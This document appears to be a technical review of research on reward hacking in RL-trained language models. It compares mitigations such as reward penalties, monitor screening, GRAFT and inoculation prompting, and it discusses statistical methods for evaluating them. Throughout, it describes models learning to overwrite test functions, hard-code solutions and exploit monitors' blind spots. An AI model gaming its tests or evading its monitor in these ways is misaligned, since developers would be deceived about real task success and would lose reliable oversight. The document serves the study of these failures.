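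Mixing reproduces only the averages. The two models may fail on different problems, and users may not want a service whose behavior changes from query to query. A developer could also do better than random mixing by sending a query to the more hack-prone model only when the task offers no loophole.

A published trade-off plot shows how much this test can change a comparison. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, plotted five mitigations by how much they reduced hacking and how much they reduced performance, using agents in video games, navigation tasks and simulated robotics. The paper sometimes calls the performance loss "performance overhead", but it reports the extra computation separately (6.7% for the combined approach). The last column here shows how much a developer could reduce hacking at the same performance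 loss by mixing reward rebalancing with the combined approach, assuming that all five mitigations have the same unmitigated baseline.

| Mitigation | Performance lost | Reduction in hacking | Reduction from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rebalancing | 3.2% | 32.4% | |
| Behavioral constraints | 5.7% | 28.1% | 41.8% |
| Multi-objective rewards | 6.8% | 41.3% | 45.9% |
| Adversarial training | 8.4% | 47.8% | 52.0% |
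| Combined approach | 9.1% | 54.6% | |

Reward rebalancing dominates behavioral constraints. Multi-objective rewards and adversarial training are on the ordinary frontier, but mixing beats both.

The plot can't establish Shihab and colleagues' claim that the combined approach is the best available trade-off. Reward rebalancing removes about 10% of hacking for each 1% of performance lost, compared with 6% for the combined approach, so the better choice depends on how much performance a developer will give up. The plot also has only one point per mitigation, and a sweep over a mitigation's settings might move its point.

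### GRAFT

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, by Ward, Hu and colleagues, proposes GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), the method with removable parameters from the previous section. GRAFT is designed to keep a model from learning to evade its monitor. It leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to choose which parameters to update.

The developer freezes the original model and adds two sets of parameters, "retain" and "forget", then deletes the forget set after training. Both sets are active while the model generates its training responses. Unflagged responses update both sets. Flagged responses update only the forget set, with updates twice as large, so that the overall push towards the flagged behavior stays the same. A flagged hack earns as much reward as an unflagged one, so evading the monitor earns the model no extra reward.

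GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. For example, a group with one correct answer, two flagged hacks and one failure might have rewards of (1, 1, 1, 0). Standard GRPO uses the mean of the whole group, 0.75, which gives the correct answer an advantage of +0.58 and the failure −1.73. Only those two responses are in the retain set, so its training signal would be mostly negative. GRAFT instead uses the mean of the unflagged responses, which gives +1.15 and −1.15.

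The retain set has to work on its own after the deletion, so GRAFT also trains it alone in an "anchor" environment without a loophole.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, with LeetCode problems as the anchor. The monitor caught every hack of one kind and none of the others. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on data that contained some hacks, and it hacked in 4.7% of responses. With a reward penalty, the flagged kind of hack disappeared, which left the 26% of unflagged hacks mentioned earlier. Every penalty size gave a similar result.

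With GRAFT, the model hacked in up to 38% of responses before the forget set was removed, and in 1.6% afterwards. The paper's text reports a solve-rate gain of roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model, but a table in its appendix implies 19 (from 60.2% to 79.2%). Unflagged kinds of hacking never became common during training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model had little to gain from exploring them because the flagged kind already earned full reward.

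Ward and colleagues simulated a developer who scores each model by its proxy reward minus twice the hack rate flagged by the monitor. When GRAFT was excluded, a penalty-trained model that hacked on 28% of responses scored highest. A plot based on the monitor's hack rate would have shown that model at zero.

### Where GRAFT falls short

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, in six simple environments. The tasks were repeating a phrase, adding numbers, sorting lists, and answering three kinds of short factual question. Hacking was possible on half the prompts. In one environment, the model could earn a bonus by adding certain filler words to its answers, and the monitor detected only some of those words.

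Penalizing or discarding flagged responses nearly eliminated flagged hacks but left high rates of unflagged ones. GRAFT led to the least hacking of all the methods and still improved on the starting model's task performance, though often by less than the penalty did. In these environments, GRAFT's anchor was the same task with a penalty for flagged responses, so GRAFT was itself partly a reward penalty. When Ward and colleagues removed the anchor training, task performance fell to near zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third.

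They also varied the quality of the monitor, from one that caught all the detectable hacks to one that caught a tenth of them. At every level, the model hacked less with GRAFT than with the penalty, but again it often solved fewer tasks.

GRAFT fails in two further tests. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model couldn't distinguish the prompts that allowed hacking from those that didn't, and it attempted hacks on all of them. It produced no honest answers for training to reinforce, and the penalty did slightly better than GRAFT on the real task. In the addition task, swapping which hacks the monitor could detect left the GRAFT-trained model hacking about 60% of the time.

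The largest test used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, half of which contained hacks, with only a fifth of the hacks labeled. They tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that told it to cheat. With that prompt, the GRAFT model never hacked, while Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning and a model trained only on clean examples each hacked on about 30% of tasks. GRAFT matched the clean-trained model's rate of correct solutions. The routing mattered, since a control that updated both sets of parameters on every example hacked on about 80% of tasks.

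Without the prompt, nearly every method hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and that same control solved more tasks than GRAFT. There was therefore little reason to prefer GRAFT for ordinary use. Ward and colleagues also point out that refusing to hack when the user asks for it may not be desirable.

They conclude that GRAFT is on the Pareto frontier in their experiments but "does not dominate". The frontier also depends on the test. On HumanEval, a control trained only in the LeetCode anchor environment dominates GRAFT because it solved 75.1% of problems, compared with 68.9% for GRAFT, and hacked no more often. On Countdown-Code, the same control barely improved on the starting model.

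These results make a good case for GRAFT where a monitor is known to miss some hacks and unflagged hacking would be harmful. They don't show how common that situation is, because Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties fail. GRAFT can also be combined with a penalty in different proportions, and a sweep over those proportions would show how much task performance is lost for each reduction in hacking.

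### Uncertainty and unequal tuning

Every point on a trade-off plot is an estimate, and selecting the frontier adds bias because it favors settings that scored well by chance. Suppose ten settings have the same true solve rate and hack rate. If the errors in the two measures are independent, on average about three settings will appear to form a frontier, and the other seven will look worse.

A plot is less misleading if it shows each training run as a faint point behind its setting's average, with horizontal and vertical error bars. The experimenter can show the uncertainty in the frontier by resampling whole runs, rebuilding the frontier each time and recording how often each setting appears on it. If a setting is on the frontier in only half of the resamples, the data don't show whether it belongs there. Training new seeds at the selected settings, as in a matched comparison, removes selection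 bias.

The same bias favors whichever method gets more tuning. Suppose two methods both have a true hack rate of 10% at the same solve rate, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. A single measurement of the first method will average 10%, while the lowest of ten measurements of the second will average about 7%.

Hypervolume favors methods tested at more settings, even when there is no noise. Adding a fourth penalty strength halfway between medium and strong, with an 18% solve rate and an 8% hack rate, raises the penalty's score from 368 to 376, although the method itself hasn't improved. Connecting neighboring settings with straight lines and measuring the enclosed area removes this advantage for added settings that fall on the lines. The area is 420 for the penalty and 354 for prompting, with or without the extra setting.

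Fair tuning means giving each method the same number of settings and the same budget for choices such as the learning rate. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT and for the penalty, but used the unmitigated run's learning rate for inoculation prompting, so their plot may understate how well inoculation prompting can do. When only half of the prompts allowed hacking, it matched GRAFT on both measures. In the six small environments, they used the best of three penalty strengths for each environment but kept GRAFT's settings nearly the same throughout, so extra tuning is unlikely to explain GRAFT's lower hack rates there.

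Wu and Tang chose α = 2 from the sweep on Phi-4-mini, so their main result for that model may slightly overstate how well the method works. They used the same value for Llama-3.2-3B without another sweep, which makes that result a fairer test.

### When a developer needs an absolute limit

The raw hack rate can matter more than the trade-off. A model that handles a million tasks a day and hacks on 1% of them produces 10,000 hacks a day, however many problems it solves. If some of those hacks disable a security check or destroy data, solving more problems elsewhere won't undo the harm. A score that subtracts a fixed amount for each hack, like the one in the simulated developer's choice, always lets enough successes outweigh a severe hack. Hypervolume also lets gains on one measure offset losses on the other.

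A developer in this position needs the absolute hack rate over all responses, because a 54.6% reduction could leave hacking at 1% or at 20%, depending on where it started. Shihab and colleagues report absolute rates for three simulated applications, where mitigation cut hacking from 11.6–18.7% of episodes to 2.9–4.2%. The agents kept 82–97% of their original performance.

Even an absolute hack rate counts minor and severe hacks equally. In the episodes that experts labeled for Shihab and colleagues, about 82% of hacks were of low or medium severity and fewer than 4% were critical. A mitigation could remove more than half of the hacks in a set like this without preventing any critical ones. Severe hacks therefore need a separate count and limit, ideally on a separate plot.

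A developer can mark the highest acceptable hack rate as a horizontal line on the trade-off plot, then choose the model furthest to the right among those on or below the line. With a limit of 10% in our example, the best single model is medium prompting, which solves 17%. Sending three quarters of queries to the medium penalty model and the rest to the strong one would solve 19% at the same average hack rate. But the medium penalty model hacks 12% of the time, so this mixture is acceptable only if the limit applies to the whole service and not to each model.

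The developer should also allow for error in the measured hack rate. A model hasn't been shown to meet the limit if its true hack rate might be above it. For example, zero hacks in 99 tasks, as in the GRAFT test with the cheating prompt, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so that result would not establish a ceiling of 1%.

Training can also aim for a ceiling on hacking directly. One method in *IR³* (2026) estimates how much of a model's reward comes from hacking and sets a ceiling on that amount. It increases the penalty on hacking while the estimate is above the ceiling and reduces it while the estimate is below. This avoids guessing the right penalty strength in advance, but the ceiling applies only to the hacking that the estimate captures.

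A ceiling on hacking can't replace the measure of task performance, because a model that declines every query meets any ceiling. Some developers will also require a minimum level of performance. Shihab and colleagues suggest that developers of safety-critical applications may accept only a 30–40% reduction in hacking to avoid losing performance. That makes sense where a weaker agent is itself dangerous, but it would be a strange choice where a single hack can be catastrophic. The minimum is a vertical line on the plot. If no model is both below the ceiling and to the right of that line, the developer should not deploy any of them, even those on the frontier.

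## What a handful of training runs can show

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce one model that hacks on most problems and another that never hacks. An experimenter therefore has to repeat each condition to separate the effect of a mitigation from the effect of the seed. Most mitigation studies use ten runs or fewer per condition, and groups this small can differ a lot by chance.

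Reinforcement learning had this problem before language models did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

### Why runs of the same recipe differ

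In the LeetCode environment with the overwritable test function, the seed sets the order of the problems and the random choices in sampling responses. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses, and each training step samples 256 responses. At that rate, about one step in five would contain a hack or an attempt. Half of runs would sample their first hack or attempt within about three steps, but one in ten would take more than ten.

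The effect of a successful hack then depends on the other responses to the same problem, because GRPO compares responses in groups of 16 in this environment. The hack's advantage is 3.87 if the other 15 responses fail, but only 0.88 if eight of them solve the problem honestly. An early hack on a hard problem therefore changes the model much more than the same hack on an easy one. The more often the model hacks, the more hacks training reinforces, so a small early difference between runs can become very large.

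*SimHack* measured how much the onset of hacking varies, defining onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. For each of eight training recipes, it took ten runs of Qwen3-4B, repeatedly split them into two groups of five, and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. The average error was 23.5%. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, had an error of 11.3%, although it was given no runs from the recipes it was predicting.

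When training stops at a fixed step, variation in when hacking takes over can look like success or failure. Suppose hacking takes over between step 150 and step 250, depending on the seed. If training ends at step 200, about half of the runs will look clean, even though all of them would have hacked eventually.

Changing only the order of the problems can greatly shift when hacking begins. The experimenters used the simulator to choose four orderings, which delayed hacking by 97% on average compared with a random ordering and three simple rules. Sorting the problems from easy to hard, a common choice in training, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives.

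Fixing one source of randomness doesn't remove much of the variation between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models from scratch and measured the standard deviation of their final loss. It was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Each figure comes from five models, but either source alone seems to produce nearly all the variation. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that even two runs with the same seed can differ, because some training software is not fully deterministic.

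### Why an average describes hacking badly

In most runs of the December 2025 benchmark, *Steering RL Training*, either the mitigation fully prevented hacking or the model ended up hacking in 40–60% of responses. The penalty with a 90% accurate monitor led to an average hack rate of 15%, but the model learned to hack in only one of the three runs. If the other two runs had hack rates of zero, the third must have had a rate of about 45%, so no run was near the average.

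A standard error can mislead when there are only a few training runs. For hack rates of 45%, 0% and 0%, the mean is 15% and the standard error is also 15 points. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, compared with about two for a large sample, so it runs from −50% to 80%. It includes negative hack rates, which are impossible, because the calculation assumes that the averages of repeated experiments would follow a bell curve.

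The same multiplier applies to task performance. In the GRAFT experiments, Ward and colleagues report that models trained with a reward penalty solved 70.7% of HumanEval problems, with a standard error of 7.8 points over three runs, so the 95% interval extends about 34 points on either side of that figure. For GRAFT, with eight runs and a standard error of 0.7 points, the interval extends less than 2 points on either side.

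### Counting hacked runs

When each run either hacks or doesn't, counting the runs that hack is more informative. If each run independently has a probability *p* of learning to hack, the probability that *n* runs all stay clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper end of an exact 95% interval for *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 2.5%. After three clean runs, that upper end is 71%, so three clean runs don't rule out a mitigation that fails more often than it works.

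Fisher's exact test can compare two conditions. It treats the total number of runs that hack as fixed and counts the ways they could fall into the two groups. Suppose all three unmitigated runs hack and none of the three mitigated runs do. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs hack, and two of them separate the groups perfectly, so the two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the lowest *p*-value the test can give with three runs per group.

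| Runs per condition | Upper limit on *p* if no run hacks | *p*-value if every run hacks in one condition and none in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 71% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 52% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 31% | 0.00001 |

Detecting smaller differences takes more runs. With ten runs per condition, ten hacked runs in one condition and five in the other give a *p*-value of 0.03, but ten and six give 0.09.

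We can apply this test to the December benchmark's claim that penalties suppress hacking better than screening. Each method was run three times with each of five monitors. Hacking went above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. The *p*-value is 0.33, so a difference this large would be unsurprising if the two methods were equally good. The benchmark's explanation, that only a penalty directly discourages hacking, may still be right.

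Fisher's test uses only the number of hacked runs, so it can be too cautious for scores that vary little. *MLToolBench* (2026) compared SPICE, a method for training machine learning agents, with ordinary reinforcement learning on the final outcome, using three runs of each. Every SPICE run beat every ordinary run, and the average lead was 20.8 percentage points on tasks like those in training. A test that used only the ranking of the six runs would again give a *p*-value of 0.10. But the ordinary runs scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, so the lead was about twenty times their standard deviation. Three runs per method are enough to establish an effect that large on such a stable measure. However, all six runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so they don't show how much the results would change with a different starting point.

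### Variation over problems, responses and runs

A reported hack rate or solve rate is an average over training runs, test problems and sampled responses, each of which adds its own error. With *R* runs, *P* problems and *S* responses per problem from each run, the variance of the average is approximately

σ²<sub>run</sub> / *R* + σ²<sub>problem</sub> / *P* + σ²<sub>response</sub> / (*RPS*)

Here σ²<sub>run</sub> is the variance between training runs, σ²<sub>problem</sub> is the variance between problems, and σ²<sub>response</sub> is the variance between one model's repeated responses to the same problem. A fuller formula adds a term for problems on which some runs do unusually well or badly. When two methods are compared on the same problems, much of the problem term cancels because a hard problem is usually hard for both.

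Only training more runs reduces the error from variation between runs. Suppose one run in three learns to hack and then hacks in 45% of its responses to every problem, while the other runs never hack. With three runs, 113 problems and ten responses per problem, variation between runs contributes 12.2 percentage points to the standard error, and variation between responses contributes 0.5. Sampling 1,000 responses per problem instead of ten would leave the total standard error almost unchanged, while training ten models instead of three would reduce it to 6.7 points.

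More responses do help when the test is small. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times each on mathematics tests. Scores for the same model varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between evaluations, mainly on tests with 30 or 40 problems. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on tests this small. When they re-evaluated several small models with published gains from reinforcement learning, the gains were within the base model's variation between evaluations.

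Noise from a small test can also make training look less stable than it is. *SD-Search* (2026) trained models with five seeds per method and tested them on several question sets. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 1 point on the single-step sets with over 3,000 questions each, and 2.2–2.8 points on a set of 125 questions.

A report should therefore state which kinds of variation its error bars cover. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which trained each configuration once, states that its confidence intervals "do not describe variation across training runs". The error bars in Ward and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-32B don't describe it either, because the experiment had 99 test tasks but only one training run per method.

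### The December benchmark's significance test

*Steering RL Training* reports significance from a paired *t*-test over problems. For each of the 113 test problems, the benchmark averages 30 scores, ten from each of three training runs, and compares the result with the same problem's average for the clean-trained baseline. The test's sample size is the number of problems, and the averaging removes the differences between runs before the test.

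In the example, one of three runs hacks in 45% of its responses, while the other two and the baseline runs never hack. Every problem's average is then close to 15%, compared with zero for the baseline, and a test across problems would give a *t*-statistic of about 30, which is highly significant. If we count runs instead, one of three hacked in one condition and none of three in the other, which gives a *p*-value of 1.

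Both calculations are correct. The *t*-test shows that these three models, as a group, would hack more than the three baseline models on new problems of the same kind. It doesn't show what would happen if someone trained three more. When one of three runs hacks, the exact 95% confidence interval for the chance that a new run hacks is 1–91%.

The benchmark's finding that perfect labels led to better coding than clean training has the same limit. Those particular models were better, but the test can't show that the method would produce better models again. There is stronger evidence that screening lowers performance less than penalties do, because that analysis treated each run as one data point. The estimated difference is 2.3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.3 points.

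### How many runs are enough

For a measure that follows a bell curve, the number of runs needed per condition is about

*n* = 15.7 × σ²<sub>run</sub> / δ²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% significance level. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a tutorial by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, introduced many reinforcement learning researchers to this kind of calculation.

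If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per condition, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 98. Variation between seeds can easily be larger than the effect under study. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs with the same settings differed from each other by more than any change to the data or recipe had achieved.

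The standard deviation depends heavily on the measure. The same three runs all reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and the length of their reasoning stayed within 132–152 words. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7–1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the formula gives only four runs per condition to detect a 2-point difference, although the true requirement is slightly higher with so few runs.

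A mitigation study can therefore have enough runs to compare solve rates but far too few to compare hack rates. Solve rates may also vary much more between runs when some hack and others don't, so the standard deviation from training without hacking may be too small to use in planning a study of hacking.

### The ten-seed study of November 2026

Wong and colleagues used ten seeds for nearly every condition in their later paper. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps in the LeetCode and medical chat environments and for 200 steps in the biography environment, where hacking started much earlier.

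In the coding environment, the main outcome was the share of runs that failed. A run failed if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the model's share of correct answers fell below half the starting model's. Without the second condition, some of the worst runs would have counted as successes. In the medical environment, where the starting model already hacked sometimes, the comparison used hack rates instead.

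The first experiments used two simple monitors: the deception probe described earlier and a Qwen3-235B judge prompted with a general description of reward hacking. When either monitor triggered a penalty, reward hacking still occurred in most runs. Even with the judge, the final solve rate was only slightly above the starting model's.

Training with perfect labels plus random errors worked better than training with a real monitor of the same or higher accuracy. Models can learn to exploit a real monitor's mistakes because, unlike random errors, they follow a pattern. More capable judges also remained more effective during training. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3-235B, although all the judges had scored similarly before training.

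#### Penalty strength

Wong and colleagues varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct answer. They also changed how readily the monitor flagged a response and compared a fixed penalty with one proportional to the monitor's score. To put these settings on one scale, they divided the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward.

Runs failed less often when this ratio was higher, with a correlation of −0.65. Light, infrequent penalties didn't reduce hacking at all. But when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, four of ten runs (40%) collapsed. A study that counted only hacks would have missed these collapses. The exact interval for the collapse rate is 12–74%, so the true risk at this penalty strength is very uncertain.

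#### Easier problems

On the standard training problems, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time, all ten unmitigated runs hacked. On an easier set, with a starting solve rate of 49%, six of ten did (*p* = 0.09). The overall case for easier problems is stronger, because hacking was also less frequent on the easier set in runs with monitors. When hacking did take over, it started about 70 steps later on the easier set (*p* < 0.001). Models that hacked also ended with a solve rate about 4 points higher on the same test problems.

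Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether easier problems had only delayed the hacking. Neither the hack rates nor the solve rates changed significantly. Easier problems may help because GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group. When a model solves more problems honestly, a hack's reward is closer to that average, so each update reinforces the hack less.

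#### The other two environments

Wong and colleagues then combined their findings in the other two environments. They made the monitors flag more responses, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or a probe with screening instead of a penalty.

In medical chat, the simple probe did not reduce hacking. The improved version cut it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of clean training, and lowered performance by 1.2 points compared with the unmitigated run. In the biography environment, the simple judge had no effect on hacking, while the improved one reduced it by 86.2 points. The improved probe reduced it by only 9 points there, and the easier biographies and the switch to screening made the probe slightly worse, so the changes don't help everywhere.

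Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance. The improved judge in medical chat matched the performance of the unmitigated run, but not necessarily that of the clean-trained baseline, so it isn't a clear exception. All the results come from one fairly small model with its reasoning turned off, in environments where the experimenters knew the loophole.

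### Why the probe worked in one study and failed in the next

None of the three runs with a probe and a penalty learned to hack in December 2025, but most of the runs with the simple probe did in November 2026. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a method that fails in more than half of its runs will have three clean runs in a row less than 13% of the time.

The studies differed in other ways too. Unlike the December probe, the simple November probe was trained without any examples of hacking from the environment itself. This probably mattered a great deal, because a November probe trained on hacks from the coding environment worked much better than the simple one. The simple probe also had a different design from the December probe, and the November runs were twice as long, which gave hacking more time to emerge.

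That probe also shows why a mitigation needs testing on new seeds. Wong and colleagues trained it on the outputs of three unmitigated runs. When they reran those three seeds with the probe as a penalty, no run hacked and the probe's scores stayed stable. But on seven new seeds, its scores shifted during training about as much as the simple probe's had. Testing only the original seeds would have made the probe look much more reliable than it was.

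Screening with perfect labels is another case where three runs looked better than ten. Its average hack rate was 0.9% over three runs in December, but four of ten runs hacked in November. If each run has a 40% chance of hacking, there is a 22% chance that none of three runs will hack. The longer training may also have contributed to the difference, so the two results don't contradict each other.

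### Seed counts in the mitigation studies

| Study | Experiment | Training runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | Penalties and screening on LeetCode | 3 |
| *Steering RL Training* | Other prompts and loopholes | 1 |
| Wong and colleagues | Monitors in three environments | 10 |
| Ward and colleagues | Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code | 8 for GRAFT, 3 for each baseline |
| Ward and colleagues | Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B | 1 |
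| *SimHack* | Onset of hacking in eight recipes | 10 |
| Wu and Tang | Unmitigated runs on LeetCode | 5 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Regularization on GSM8K | 3 |
| *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* | A mitigation in a small simulated task | mostly 1 |

The last study in the table shows another danger of small experiments. Its training runs were hundreds of times shorter than those in the work it extended, and no hacking was observed with a learned version of the mitigation. The paper warns that the agent may not have hacked because it had hardly learned anything, since "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack".

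Ward and colleagues' extra GRAFT runs make their estimate for GRAFT more precise, but the baseline estimates are still uncertain. Two of their three unmitigated runs collapsed, so the average for that condition depends heavily on which seeds they used. When 11 runs are split three and eight between two conditions, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.006, compared with 0.002 for a split of five and six. Some extra runs for a new method are reasonable when it is compared with many baselines, because every comparison uses them, but three runs are few for a baseline that sometimes collapses.

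Cost is the main reason studies use so few training runs. In the December benchmark, a run that recorded the model's internal activations cost about $60, so ten would cost about $600. Ten runs are affordable for a model with 4 billion parameters but not for a frontier model. The results from *SimHack* suggest that using smaller models could be a partial solution, since runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model helped predict when hacking would begin in a model almost seven times as large. It is unclear whether this would work across a much bigger difference in size.

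### Reporting a small number of runs

The simplest improvement is to plot every run's solve rate and hack rate, as in the earlier trade-off plots. A second chart can show each run's hack rate over training and whether hacking was still increasing when training stopped. Runs that haven't hacked by the last step need a separate marker, because their onset is unknown. *SimHack* records the last step as the onset for such runs, which makes the average onset look earlier than it is.

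A paper should report the number of failed runs, with an exact interval, next to the average. For continuous measures, an experimenter can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws runs at random with replacement, recalculates the average each time and reports the range of results. The bootstrap has to draw whole runs, because drawing individual responses would treat thousands of outputs from one model as independent evidence about the training method.

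A bootstrap can't make up for having very few runs. If three runs are all clean, every resample is clean too, so the bootstrap interval for the chance of hacking goes from zero to zero. The exact interval goes up to 71%.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) made bootstrap intervals common in reinforcement learning. It also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of scores before averaging. The interquartile mean works well for comparing typical performance on many tasks, but it is a poor summary of hacking. If two of ten runs hack constantly and the other eight never do, the interquartile mean of their hack rates is zero.

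Each method should get the same amount of tuning and, where possible, the same number of seeds. The final comparison should use new seeds.

Testing many methods also produces false positives. The December benchmark combined five monitors with two methods and compared each combination with the baseline on two measures, for 20 comparisons. At its significance threshold of 0.01, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 18% if the comparisons were independent. At the more common threshold of 0.05, it would be 64%.

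The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons at an overall level of 0.05, each one needs a *p*-value below 0.0025. Five runs per condition can't reach that threshold even if the two conditions separate perfectly, and six barely can. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

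Wong and colleagues looked for features of a response that correlated with mistakes by the judge. Of 70 tests, 37 had a *p*-value below 0.05, compared with three or four expected by chance. All 37 passed the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and 26 passed Bonferroni. They caution that the *p*-values are approximate because responses from the same run are not independent. Correcting for multiple tests does not fix this.

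### Showing that a mitigation preserves performance

*Steering RL Training* counted a mitigation as successful if its hack rate was not significantly higher than the clean-trained baseline's and its solve rate was not significantly lower. This rule is easier to pass in a weak experiment, because a small, noisy study will often find no significant difference in either rate even when the true difference is large.

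A non-inferiority test avoids this by assuming that a new treatment is unacceptably worse than the existing one unless the data show otherwise. Medical researchers use it to test whether a cheaper or safer drug works nearly as well as an existing one. Before the experiment, they choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept. Afterward, they calculate a confidence interval for the loss, and the new treatment passes only if the whole interval is below the margin.

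Suppose a clean-trained model solves 22% of problems, a mitigated model solves 21%, and the margin is 2 points. The standard deviation between runs is 2 points in both conditions.

| Runs per condition | 95% interval for the loss, in points | Significant loss? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.5 to 5.5 | No | No |
| 10 | −0.9 to 2.9 | No | No |
| 40 | 0.1 to 1.9 | Yes | Yes |

With three runs, the mitigated model passes a rule like the benchmark's, although the data are compatible with a loss of 5.5 points. If the starting model solved 12%, a loss that large would be more than half of the gain from clean training. With 40 runs, the loss is statistically significant but small enough to accept. Under a rule based only on significance, the mitigation would pass after three runs and fail after 40, even though the measured loss was the same.

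The margin should depend on how much clean training improves performance. In this example, it adds 10 points, so a 2-point margin allows the mitigation to lose a fifth of that gain. If the mitigation actually causes no loss, about 16 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 2 points. A 1-point margin would take about 63 runs per condition, or roughly 500 to 750 GPU-hours at the 8 to 12 GPU-hours that each of Wong and colleagues' runs needed. An experimenter without that much compute can still report the interval and the largest loss within it.

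The same approach works for hacking. To show that a training method leads to hacking in fewer than 5% of runs, an experimenter would need 72 runs, all without hacking. A developer who only wants to deploy one finished model has an easier task, because variation between seeds no longer matters. They can test that model on as many problems as their budget allows, but the result won't apply to the next model they train the same way.

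## Inoculation prompting, environment hardening and debate with task performance counted

Penalties and screening need a monitor that recognizes hacks. Developers can also change the prompts a model trains on, close the loopholes that hacks exploit, or help the judge that scores the model. These methods can also lower task performance, and studies of them measure the loss in very different ways.

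### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then removes it at test time. For example, if the training data contains hard-coded solutions, a developer might add "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that telling a model to hack in its training prompts removes the pressure to learn the behavior. If the model already hacks when told to, training on hacked examples changes its weights little, so its behavior without the instruction changes little.

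In an extreme case with GRPO, the instruction turns every response to a problem into a hack, so the rewards are all equal and the update reinforces neither hacking nor problem-solving. Inoculation can therefore keep a model from practicing the task in reinforcement learning, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the model imitates the same fixed examples with or without the instruction.

### Supervised fine-tuning

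Wichers and colleagues tested four settings, with at least five training runs for most results:

| Wanted skill | Unwanted behavior in the training data | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| Solving Python problems | Hard-coding the visible test | Qwen2-7B base |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving high ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Always agreeing with the user's answer | Gemma 2B Instruct |
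| Writing persuasive Reddit replies | Toxicity | Qwen2-7B base |

In every setting, at least some inoculation prompts reduced the unwanted behavior without much loss of the wanted skill. Even in the hardest coding test, where every training example was a hack, two of the four prompts produced a model that solved more problems than the starting model.

That gain can't have come from imitating correct solutions, because the training data contained none. Wichers and colleagues think the base model learned to follow instructions and write valid Python. Mixtral Instruct, which already followed instructions, improved only slightly on the same kind of data. The coding result therefore doesn't show that models trained with inoculation still learn to solve difficult problems, which is the usual aim of reinforcement learning.

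Most of the prompts that reduced agreement with wrong answers also slightly lowered accuracy on the divisor problems. When the Reddit data contained no toxicity, the inoculation instruction still made the model worse at following other instructions. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more likely to misbehave when prompted to.

### Reinforcement learning

*Steering RL Training* tested several inoculation prompts on its LeetCode benchmark. One told the model that its only objective was to pass the tests, and another asked it to look for exploits in the environment. Some versions also explained that the model could define its own evaluation function.

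Protection was partial and varied widely, from runs that rarely hacked once the prompt was gone to runs that hacked almost all the time. The passing-tests prompt with the explanation of the loophole gave the best protection but also lowered coding performance the most. With three runs per prompt, that ranking is uncertain. This prompt also has limited practical use, because a developer who can describe a loophole that precisely can usually close it.

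In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues found a much sharper difference: the model hacked nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it. But this came with the early drop in true reward described above, from which the model only partly recovered.

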